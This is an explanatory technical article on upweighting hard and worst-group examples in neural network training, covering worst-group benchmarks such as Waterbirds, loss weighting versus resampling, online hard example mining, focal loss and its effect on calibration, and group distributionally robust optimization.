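# Upweighting Hard and Worst-Group Examples in Neural Network Training

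## Why train more on hard or rare examples?

Upweighting means giving some training examples more influence than others on what a neural network learns. Developers use it when a network does well overall but fails on particular kinds of input. For example, an image classifier might recognize gulls over the sea but miss them in front of a forest, or a comment filter might flag harmless posts because they mention a religion. These inputs are usually a small part of the training data, so they have little influence in ordinary training. Upweighting methods differ mainly in how they pick the examples to emphasize. Some use the network's current errors, while others need labels showing which group each example belongs to.

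### How a good average can coexist with a failing group

A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input $x$ with a correct label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ turns the network's output on an example into a number that is larger the more wrong the output is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

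$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples (often between 16 and a few hundred).

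Suppose that 1% of the examples form a distinct group, and that a network gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 99%. A second network that gets the whole group right but errs on 2% of the remaining examples has an accuracy of 98.02%, so anyone who chooses between them by average accuracy will pick the first.

The gradient averages over examples in the same proportions. A badly wrong example has a larger gradient than an easy one, but only up to a limit. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the correct label is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability given to that label, so its size never exceeds 1. Ninety-nine easy examples at $p = 0.98$ together contribute 1.98 at the output, about twice as much as one example on which the network is completely wrong.

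Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds in which this happens by design. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is then a spurious correlation, an incidental feature that goes with the label for most of the training data but not for all groups in it. A group here is a predefined subset, usually one combination of a label and another attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. With the minibatches of 128 that Sagawa and colleagues used, about one batch in five contains no such image.

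In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured its accuracy on each group. It correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, its average accuracy is 97.3%. Classifying every waterbird on land correctly would raise that average by only about 0.3 points. Researchers in the area therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 72.6% for this network.

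### The four standard benchmarks

Most of the experiments on groups use Waterbirds and three larger data sets. In CelebA, the model must tell whether the person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair; 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set do. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", and 30% of the other pairs. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and comments that mention a demographic identity are toxic about twice as often as the others.

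The group sizes below come from Sagawa and colleagues, except those for CivilComments, which come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The accuracies are Liu and colleagues' measurements for ERM.

| Benchmark | Attribute correlated with the label | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
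| Waterbirds | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (4.7%) | 92.6% | 57.4% |

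Two groupings of CivilComments are in use. The four groups in the table reflect whether a comment mentions any identity, but not which one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks, instead pairs each of eight identities with each label. This makes 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The 57.4% is the lowest accuracy among those 16 groups.

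ERM's worst-group accuracy also varies widely with training details. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group after a single pass over the data, and 97.3% and 60.0% after training to convergence. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and reached 85.5% on the worst group with plain ERM. The size of any reported improvement over ERM therefore depends heavily on how the ERM baseline was trained and tuned.

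### Why more data is often not the answer

One remedy for a rare group is to collect more examples of it, but this can take many labels. If the group makes up 1% of incoming data and nobody can recognize its members before labeling, getting 100 more examples takes about 10,000 new labels. Labels can be expensive even when the judgments are easy. In CivilComments, at least ten crowdworkers reviewed each of the roughly 450,000 comments, for a total of about 4.5 million judgments.

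Crowdworkers can label comments, but some examples need an expert. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, list fraud detection and the identification of rare diseases among the fields where models favor the subgroups with the most data. In these fields, a correct label may require an investigator or a specialist physician. Such people are few, and the cases the model gets wrong are likely to take them longest. A developer may have a few dozen expert-labeled failures and no prospect of more for months. Upweighting requires only computation, and it gives those examples more influence on the network than they would have from their number alone.

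Upweighting does not add information, though. A network trained on the same 56 images twenty times each still has only 56 images to learn from, and it may memorize them. Group labels also take work, since somebody has to record the background of every bird or the identities mentioned in every comment. Liu et al. and Idrissi et al. both give this work as the reason for interest in methods that use the model's errors to infer which examples matter.

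### Three causes of a high loss

Those methods rely on the loss, which can be high for different reasons. For example, a network might give a probability of 5% to the recorded label of each of three Waterbirds images. The first shows a cormorant so blurred that its outline is hard to make out, the second shows a clearly visible gull in front of a bamboo forest, and the third shows a sparrow mislabeled as a waterbird. All three have a loss of 3.0 and the same gradient at the network's output.

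Giving the gull more weight is likely to help, because it pushes the network to use the bird and ignore the background, which also helps with other gulls on land. The benefit of giving the blurred cormorant more weight depends on whether the image has enough detail to learn from. Giving the sparrow more weight trains the network toward a false answer.

The causes also occur together. Koh and colleagues point out that some of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments may come from groups that are intrinsically harder or have noisier labels, because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. They could not test this by training a separate model on each group, because some groups are too small to train a good model alone. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data. Waterbirds also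 has known labeling errors, which Hill and colleagues leave uncorrected, as is standard practice.

Errors are a real but rather weak signal that an example belongs to a rare group. Liu and colleagues gathered the training examples that a briefly trained ERM model got wrong and checked which groups they came from. On Waterbirds, 19.1% of these errors were waterbirds on land, about sixteen times that group's share of the data. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% came from the worst group, against a base rate of 1.0%. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. On MultiNLI, the ERM model got 80.4% of the smallest group right, but only 77.0% of contradictions without negation words, a group with 57,498 training examples.

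### Loss weights, sampling and selection

A developer can emphasize chosen examples through loss weighting or resampling. Loss weighting multiplies an example's loss, and so its gradient, by a number greater than one. Resampling draws the example into minibatches more often without changing the loss. In the Waterbirds dataset, if every group is equally likely at each draw, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average in 4,795 draws.

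Selection drops the other examples instead. Idrissi and colleagues test a version that cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training, which leaves 224 of the original 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Selection can also be based on the loss during training. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick compute the loss on every candidate region of an image and update the network only on the regions with the highest loss.

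Loss weighting and resampling aim at the same average. Suppose that group $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the data and that the developer wants it to count as a share $a_i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient on an example from the group, the same for all members to keep things simple. Weighting draws from group $i$ with probability $f_i$ and multiplies the gradient by $a_i/f_i$, so the expected gradient is

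$$\sum_i f_i \cdot \frac{a_i}{f_i}\, g_i = \sum_i a_i\, g_i .$$

Resampling draws from the group with probability $a_i$ and uses $g_i$ unchanged, which gives the right-hand side directly, so the two agree in expectation.

Weighting and resampling differ in how much single draws vary around that expectation. An and colleagues show that, for a single parameter, the variance contains the terms $\frac{a_i^2}{f_i} g_i^2$ under weighting and $a_i g_i^2$ under resampling, with the same squared mean subtracted from both. For a group that makes up 1% of the data and should count for half, the coefficients are 25 and 0.5. Weighting draws the group once in a hundred draws on average and multiplies its gradient by 50, while resampling draws it half the time and leaves its gradient unscaled.

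Weighting the loss and resampling the data can lead training to different minima. An and colleagues analyze a one-parameter loss with two minima, where the better minimum belongs to a group that should count for 60% but makes up 10% of the data. Their stability conditions imply that training with loss weights stays near the better minimum only for learning rates (step sizes) up to 1/3, while training with resampling stays there for rates up to 2. At a rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started next to the better minimum ended in the worse one, while a resampled run stayed near the better one. In a second example, a weighted run moved to the worse minimum even at a rate of 0.12. These are toy problems with one example per step, and larger minibatches reduce the noise under both methods. The results are still a good reason not to treat weighting and resampling as interchangeable when the weights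 are large.

### Ancestors: AdaBoost and bootstrapping

Weighting and selecting examples by error are both older than deep learning. Boosting, which *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) describes as a general method for improving the accuracy of any given learning algorithm, uses weighting. Its best-known form is AdaBoost, from *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997), which trains a series of simple classifiers on the same data with different weights and then has them vote. If the current classifier has a weighted error rate $\varepsilon$, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every correctly classified example by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ and rescales all the weights to sum to one, so the misclassified examples hold exactly half the total weight. If the first classifier fails on 1% of equally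 weighted examples, each failure counts 99 times as much as a success in the next round. Mislabeled examples gain weight by the same rule, which is why AdaBoost performs poorly when labels are wrong.

Selecting training examples by the model's errors goes back at least to face detection in the mid-1990s. A detector of that period slid a small window across an image and decided at each position whether it held a face. Examples of faces were easy to gather, but the other class was everything that isn't a face. Shrivastava and colleagues note that in sliding-window detection there may be 100,000 background examples for every object. Most of those are easy to classify, and a random sample would include few of the patches that look like faces.

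Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, dealt with this using a procedure that became known as bootstrapping. Training starts with all the faces and a small random set of background patches. The detector then runs on more images, its false alarms are added to the training set as background examples, and training resumes on the enlarged set. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same approach to train a neural network, so they did not have to hand-pick a set of non-face images that covered every possibility.

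## How do object detectors focus training on hard examples?

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Most detectors do this by classifying a large number of candidate regions by the kind of object each contains, if any. Nearly all the candidates are background. Two-stage detectors first run a step that proposes regions likely to contain an object. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, this reduces the ratio of background to objects to around 70 to one, compared with 100,000 to one for sliding windows.

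One-stage detectors skip the proposals, so they face much more of the imbalance. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced one called RetinaNet, which classifies boxes at fixed positions, known as anchors. It places nine anchors of different sizes and shapes at every position on five grids. An image of 600 by 1,000 pixels has around 100,000 anchors, 84,375 of them on the finest grid. An anchor counts as foreground if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated object, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. Only a few anchors in a typical image meet this threshold. Most of the others are patches of sky or road that the network soon classifies correctly, but there are so many that they dominate the average loss.

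### Online hard example mining

Bootstrapping, which worked for face detectors in the 1990s, periodically freezes the model to search many images for false alarms. This would dramatically slow the training of deep networks, which take hundreds of thousands of small training steps. Shrivastava and colleagues instead look for hard examples within the current minibatch, since a single image already has about 2,000 candidate regions. Their method, online hard example mining (OHEM), freezes the model for only one step at a time.

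"Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining" adds hard example mining to Fast R-CNN, a two-stage detector usually trained with hand-set sampling rules. Each minibatch has 128 regions, 64 from each of two images. The usual sampler discards background regions at random until a quarter of the batch is foreground. It also considers only background regions that overlap an object with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.1, on the theory that regions near objects are the confusing ones. That rule excludes hard background elsewhere in the image, such as a coat on a hanger that looks like a person.

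OHEM replaces these rules with the following steps:

1. The convolutional part of the network processes the image once, which gives a feature map that all the regions share.
2. A read-only copy of the region classifier runs forward on every candidate region and computes its loss.
3. The algorithm sorts the regions by loss. It keeps the one with the highest loss, removes all others that overlap it with an IoU above 0.7, and repeats this with the next region that remains.
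4. The regular classifier runs forward and backward on the 64 hardest regions left in each image, and only these update the network.

The third step is needed because overlapping regions tend to have similar losses. Without it, one difficult spot covered by 30 nearly identical regions could fill almost half of an image's quota. The read-only copy just saves time. Setting the loss of the easy regions to zero would give the same update, but the software at the time would still have run the backward pass on those regions, which took more than twice as long. Even with the copy, the method lengthened a training step on the larger of two test networks from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

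OHEM has no fixed ratio of foreground to background. Fast R-CNN loses about 3 points of accuracy if it samples at random without a fixed ratio, because background then fills the batch. Under OHEM, if a class is sampled too rarely, its loss rises until its regions are among the hardest and are selected. The mix can also vary by image. All 64 selected regions may be background if the only object is easy, such as a car seen from a standard angle, or foreground if the background is easy, such as plain sky.

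The standard measure of a detector is average precision (AP). To compute it for a class, we rank the detections by confidence and average the precision (the share of detections that are correct) over different levels of recall (the share of objects found). The results below are mean APs over the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, where a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network |
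|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, any background | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| Random sampling, background with IoU of at least 0.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| 2,048 regions per batch, higher learning rate | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| OHEM | 62.0 | 69.9 |

With the smaller network, OHEM scored 2.4 points higher than training with the usual overlap heuristic and 4.8 points higher than training without the heuristic. The heuristic did not help the larger network, where OHEM scored 2.4 to 2.7 points higher than training with or without it.

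Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether selection is necessary, since easy regions have small gradients anyway. They trained with batches of 2,048 regions, about half of all the candidates from two images. These batches did better than random batches of 128 but still scored more than a point below OHEM. OHEM also reached the lowest average loss over all regions, including the easy ones it had mostly skipped.

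OHEM raised Fast R-CNN's AP from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO, a larger and more difficult benchmark that averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The effect varied a lot by class. With the larger network on PASCAL VOC 2007, AP rose from 37.8 to 46.5 for bottles but fell from 74.6 to 71.2 for aeroplanes. Shrivastava and colleagues do not explain why some classes benefit much more than others.

### Focal loss

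OHEM makes a hard cut: a region is either in the batch or has no influence at all. Focal loss keeps every region and reduces the loss of the easy ones smoothly. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for an anchor, so that the cross-entropy is $-\log p_t$. Lin and colleagues multiply this by a factor that shrinks as $p_t$ grows:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

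The focusing parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the loss falls as $p_t$ rises, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, an anchor at $p_t = 0.9$ has a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, and one at 0.968 has about a thousandth. A misclassified anchor, with $p_t$ below 0.5, keeps at least a quarter of its loss.

Training depends on the gradient, which follows from the chain rule. Let $x_t$ be the network's raw score in favor of the correct answer, with $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-x_t})$. Then $dp_t/dx_t = p_t(1-p_t)$, and

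$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{FL}}{dx_t} = \left[\gamma(1-p_t)^{\gamma-1}\log p_t - \frac{(1-p_t)^{\gamma}}{p_t}\right]p_t(1-p_t) = (1-p_t)^{\gamma}\left(\gamma\, p_t\log p_t + p_t - 1\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this reduces to $p_t - 1$, the cross-entropy gradient.

Suppose an image has 100,000 easy anchors at $p_t = 0.99$ and 100 hard ones at $p_t = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the easy anchors have a total loss of about 1,005 and the hard ones about 230, so the hard ones contribute only 19% of the loss. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ reduces these totals to about 0.1 and 187.

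| | One easy anchor | One hard anchor | Share from the 100 hard anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, loss | 0.0101 | 2.30 | 18.6% |
| Focal loss, loss | 0.000001 | 1.87 | 99.9% |
| Cross-entropy, gradient size | 0.01 | 0.90 | 8.3% |
| Focal loss, gradient size | 0.000003 | 1.10 | 99.7% |

Focal loss raises the hard anchor's gradient from 0.90 to 1.10, even though it lowers the anchor's loss. This happens because improving the prediction reduces both the cross-entropy term and the factor $(1-p_t)^\gamma$ that multiplies it. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) shows that the focal gradient is larger than the cross-entropy gradient whenever $p_t$ is below a threshold that depends on $\gamma$. The threshold is about 0.4 for $\gamma = 1$, and solving the paper's formula for $\gamma = 2$ gives about 0.3.

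In practice, Lin and colleagues also multiply the loss by a class weight, $\alpha$ for foreground anchors and $1-\alpha$ for background:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -\alpha_t(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

Class weights alone can't separate easy background from hard background, since both get the same weight. The best class weight also depends on $\gamma$. With plain cross-entropy, the best value was $\alpha = 0.75$, which favors the rare foreground. With $\gamma = 2$, it was 0.25, which gives a background anchor three times the class weight of a foreground anchor. The foreground no longer needs a larger class weight once the focusing factor has reduced the loss from easy background.

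The start of training needs separate treatment because a new network gives every anchor a foreground probability of about 0.5. None of the background is easy yet, and 100,000 anchors with a loss of 0.69 each add up to a total of about 69,000. Lin and colleagues set the bias of the last layer so that every anchor starts with a foreground probability of 0.01, which cuts the background's initial cross-entropy by a factor of almost 70. They also divide the summed loss by the number of foreground anchors rather than all anchors, because most anchors contribute almost nothing to the loss.

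### How much does focal loss improve accuracy?

The initialization turned out to matter more than anything else. RetinaNet with ordinary cross-entropy and the default initialization diverged, but with the 0.01 starting probability the same network reached 30.2 AP on COCO. Class weights added 0.9 points, for 31.1, and focal loss another 2.9, for 34.0. These results are for a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), with the best $\alpha$ for each $\gamma$:

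| $\gamma$ | Best $\alpha$ | AP on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced cross-entropy) | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

Performance is fairly flat between 1 and 2 and drops off at 5, so it is possible to focus too much.

With the larger ResNet-101 backbone, Lin and colleagues found that focal loss reached 36.0 AP, compared with 32.8 for the best OHEM setting. OHEM was also sensitive to its settings. With the same overlap threshold, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 anchors lowered its AP from 32.8 to 27.6. Enforcing a 1:3 ratio of foreground to background made OHEM worse in every setting that allows a direct comparison. The team proposing focal loss ran these OHEM experiments, although they report trying other variants without finding a better one.

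In experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, OHEM beat training on a much larger share of the regions. Those larger batches used plain cross-entropy, in a two-stage detector whose proposal step had already removed most of the easy background. Lin and colleagues trained on all 100,000 anchors with a loss that discounts the easy ones. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict. Together, the two experiments suggest that easy background harms training through its total weight, and that it can safely stay in the batch if that weight is small enough.

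Lin and colleagues also measured how the loss is distributed across anchors. They ran a trained model on random images and computed the loss on about 10 million background anchors and 100,000 foreground anchors for different values of $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$ made little difference to the foreground distribution, where the hardest 20% of anchors accounted for about half of the loss at any setting. For the background, a higher $\gamma$ concentrated the loss on the hardest anchors, and at $\gamma = 2$ a small fraction of background anchors supplied the vast majority of it. The focusing factor therefore mainly reduces the contribution of easy background anchors.

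Before RetinaNet, one-stage detectors were faster than two-stage detectors but clearly less accurate. With a larger image size and longer training, RetinaNet reached 39.1 AP on COCO's test set, while the closest one-stage detector in the comparison reached 33.2 and the best two-stage detector reached 36.8.

The exact formula doesn't seem to be crucial. Lin and colleagues tried a second loss, which steepens and shifts the cross-entropy curve instead of multiplying it:

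$$\mathrm{FL}^*(x_t) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \sigma(\gamma x_t + \beta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" reports that two settings of an alternative form of the focal loss gave 33.8 and 33.9 AP, against 34.0 for the original. The paper predicts that any loss that similarly discounts well-classified examples will do as well. However, the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once $p_t$ passes a threshold, was unstable in early experiments and gave no meaningful results.

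Lin and colleagues also remark that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss such as the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors because they may be outliers. Focal loss instead reduces the influence of examples with small errors. Suppose annotators overlooked a pedestrian, so an anchor on that person counts as background, and the network correctly gives "person" a probability of 0.95. Then $p_t$ is 0.05, and the anchor keeps 90% of its loss while easy background keeps almost none. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, found a substantial number of unlabeled objects in the data for an open-vocabulary detector, many of which a trained model could reliably find.

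### What does focal loss do to confidence scores?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. AP doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration matters when someone uses the scores as probabilities or shows only detections above a fixed threshold.

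If 90% of the inputs of some kind belong to a class, the average cross-entropy on them is lowest when the network outputs 0.9 for that class. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal et al., 2020) proves that focal loss lacks this property for any $\gamma$ above zero. The outputs that minimize focal loss still rank the classes correctly, so the network predicts the most likely class, but the probabilities are generally wrong. With two classes, they are too close to 0.5 unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

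They also give a formula that recovers the true probability from the output. With two classes, an output of $q$ corresponds to

$$\eta = \frac{h(q)}{h(q)+h(1-q)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}v\log v}.$$

For $\gamma = 2$ and $q = 0.70$, this gives about 0.91. A detector that has perfectly minimized the focal loss will therefore score a region at 0.70 when the chance of an object is about 91%. The class weight of 0.25 lowers foreground scores further, so a score of 0.70 then corresponds to a chance of about 97%.

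Real networks don't perfectly minimize their loss over all possible data. They fit a finite training set, and with cross-entropy they tend to become overconfident, because they can keep lowering the training loss by making correct predictions more extreme. Focal loss pushes the other way. Mukhoti and colleagues show that it is an upper bound on a quantity that rewards spread-out predictions:

$$\mathrm{FL} \ge \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p) - \gamma\, H(\hat p)$$

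Here $q$ is the distribution given by the label, $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the prediction is uncertain.

In these experiments, focal loss often had a large effect on the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, calibration error fell from 17.5% with cross-entropy to 5.1% with focal loss at $\gamma = 3$, while the share of misclassified images stayed near 23%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a text benchmark, focal loss instead raised calibration error from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best correction there was to sharpen the predictions, which means the model had become underconfident.

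The two papers are compatible if overconfidence from overfitting and underconfidence from the loss partly cancel out. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with 10 classes, fit this explanation. The best $\gamma$ for calibration was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It rose to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on only a tenth of the data. Networks that overfit more can benefit from a higher $\gamma$, which pushes them more strongly toward underconfidence. On most of 30 further data sets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss.

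In experiments, detectors trained with focal loss were also less confident. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) reports that focal loss prevented overconfident predictions in RetinaNet with standard settings. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) attributes RetinaNet's low scores and underconfidence to focal loss, and finds that rescaling the scores after training reduces the error.

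A detector can keep focal loss and still be better calibrated. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), fine-tuning RetinaNet with an added calibration term cut its calibration error on COCO from 21.9% to 9.7% but lowered AP by 0.7 points. Correcting the scores after training may work even better. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a comparison on COCO in which isotonic regression, which fits a monotone curve from scores to observed precision, gave a calibration error more than 7 points lower than that of a detector with calibration built into its training.

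### How do current detectors use focal loss?

Many current detectors descend from DETR, which replaces the dense grid with a few hundred learned slots called object queries. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each annotated object with one query, and the remaining queries count as background. This reduces the imbalance, but an image with 300 queries and five objects still has 59 background queries per object, not far from the ratio in two-stage detectors.

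Focal loss became the usual classification loss for DETR detectors through an influential variant, Deformable DETR. Most later variants adopted its losses, according to *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (2023). Papers from 2026 still use the 2017 formula. *FogTTA* uses it for detection in fog, *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* for adding new classes to a trained detector, and *Fear of Memorizing Objects* for training a detector that looks for whatever object a given 3D model describes.

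Others have changed how they treat foreground predictions. The original focal loss trains each of these toward a score of 1, however badly its box fits the object. *Align-DETR* (2023) introduced a "soft" variant whose target combines the current score with the quality of the box, and kept ordinary focal loss for the background. *WildDet3D* (2026) uses the target

$$t = p^{0.25}\cdot \mathrm{IoU}^{0.75},$$

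so a prediction with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.6 has a target of 0.64. Its foreground loss is cross-entropy toward this target with no focusing factor, while unmatched queries keep the factor at $\gamma = 2$. *Integrating Diverse Assignment Strategies into DETRs* (2026) makes the same split, with plain cross-entropy toward a quality score for the foreground and focal loss for the background.

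This division fits Lin and colleagues' finding that $\gamma$ barely changed how RetinaNet's loss was distributed over foreground examples. Its effect on background examples was large, and these designs keep that part of focal loss.

*WildDet3D* takes its classification loss, with small changes, from Meta's SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines every instance of a concept named in a short phrase. *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language* (2026) gives the SAM 3 losses in full, and they have the same asymmetry between matched and unmatched queries. SAM 3 also applies a focal loss to the individual pixels of each outline, for which *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) gives the usual values $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 2$. *SAM 3* (2025) uses plain cross-entropy for deciding whether the concept appears in the image at all. The model makes this decision once per phrase and image,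 so easy background predictions can't dominate this loss.

SAM 3's developers also revived a method close to bootstrapping. They collected phrases for which an earlier version of the model had predicted outlines even though the image contained no such object, and added these phrases to the training data as negatives. Using more of them per image improved every accuracy measure the developers tracked, with the largest gain in deciding whether a concept is present.

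Detectors have become much more accurate since RetinaNet. The largest model in *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) reaches 57.8 AP on COCO, but architecture, pretraining and matching have also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the loss. Small objects remain difficult. The paper's small model scores 70.3 AP on large objects, up from its predecessor's 65.7, but only 31.4 on small ones, up from 30.4.

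For the smallest objects, the problem can arise before the loss is computed. YOLO26, the 2026 release of a widely deployed family of real-time detectors, makes 8,400 dense predictions per image during training. In earlier versions, a grid position could count as foreground for an object only if its center lay inside the object's box. An object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid might contain no center, so it had no foreground examples and contributed no gradient for any loss to increase. Jocher and colleagues fix this by enlarging such boxes while the detector selects foreground positions, then using the true box for everything that follows. They also remove Distribution Focal Loss, but despite its name, it predicts the edges of boxes, and removing it doesn't change how the detector weights hard examples.

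## How does group DRO train for the worst group?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a network to minimize its average loss on the group where that loss is highest. The developer defines the groups before training, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, whereas OHEM and focal loss judge each example separately by its current loss. Earlier work had used this idea to handle changes in the mix of labels or data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to networks large enough to fit all their training data, and found that it works well only if the networks are prevented from fitting it all.

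### The objective

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. ERM minimizes the average of these group losses, weighted by group size. Group DRO minimizes the largest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on a group with 95% of the data and 1.0 on a group with the other 5%, while a second network has losses of 0.4 and 0.5 on the same groups. The first network is better under ERM because its average loss is lower, at 0.145 against 0.405. Under group DRO, the second is better because its worst group loss is 0.5 instead of 1.0. Group size doesn't affect this comparison, so in Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

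An equivalent form of the objective gives each group a weight $q_g$, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

A weighted average of the group losses can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the worst group has all the weight. The maximum over the weights is therefore the worst group's loss.

The second form also explains the method's name. Each choice of $q$ describes a population with those group proportions. If the worst-group loss is 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.5 for every such mixture, though it may be higher on a population that contains a new group. Other versions of DRO guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data, which can push training toward implausible cases. Using groups limits the method to shifts that the developer has a reason to expect. Training requires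 a group label for every example, but at test time the network needs only the input.

### The algorithm

The most direct approach would be to train only on the current worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually and alternates between two updates. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write out the version for minibatches:

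1. Compute each group's average loss on the batch, multiply its weight by an exponential of that loss, and rescale the weights to sum to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$.

The first update is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so the exponent is the step size $\eta$ times the gradient. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive.

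For example, suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.5. The first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.553$ and the second $0.5 \times e^{0.6} \approx 0.911$. Dividing both by their sum gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. The gradient step then uses 0.38 times the first group's gradient plus 0.62 times the second's.

If the losses stayed the same, ten such updates would give the second group more than 99% of the weight. Actual training uses smaller steps. At the default step size of 0.01 in Park and colleagues' experiments, the shift from 0.50 to 0.62 would take 50 updates.

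The weights reflect the sum of all past losses. When the second group's loss falls to the level of the first, the weights stop changing, and the second group keeps the extra weight that brought its loss down. The first group regains weight only if its loss becomes higher than the second's. The rule doesn't depend on why a loss is high, so a group whose loss stays high because of wrong labels will keep gaining weight.

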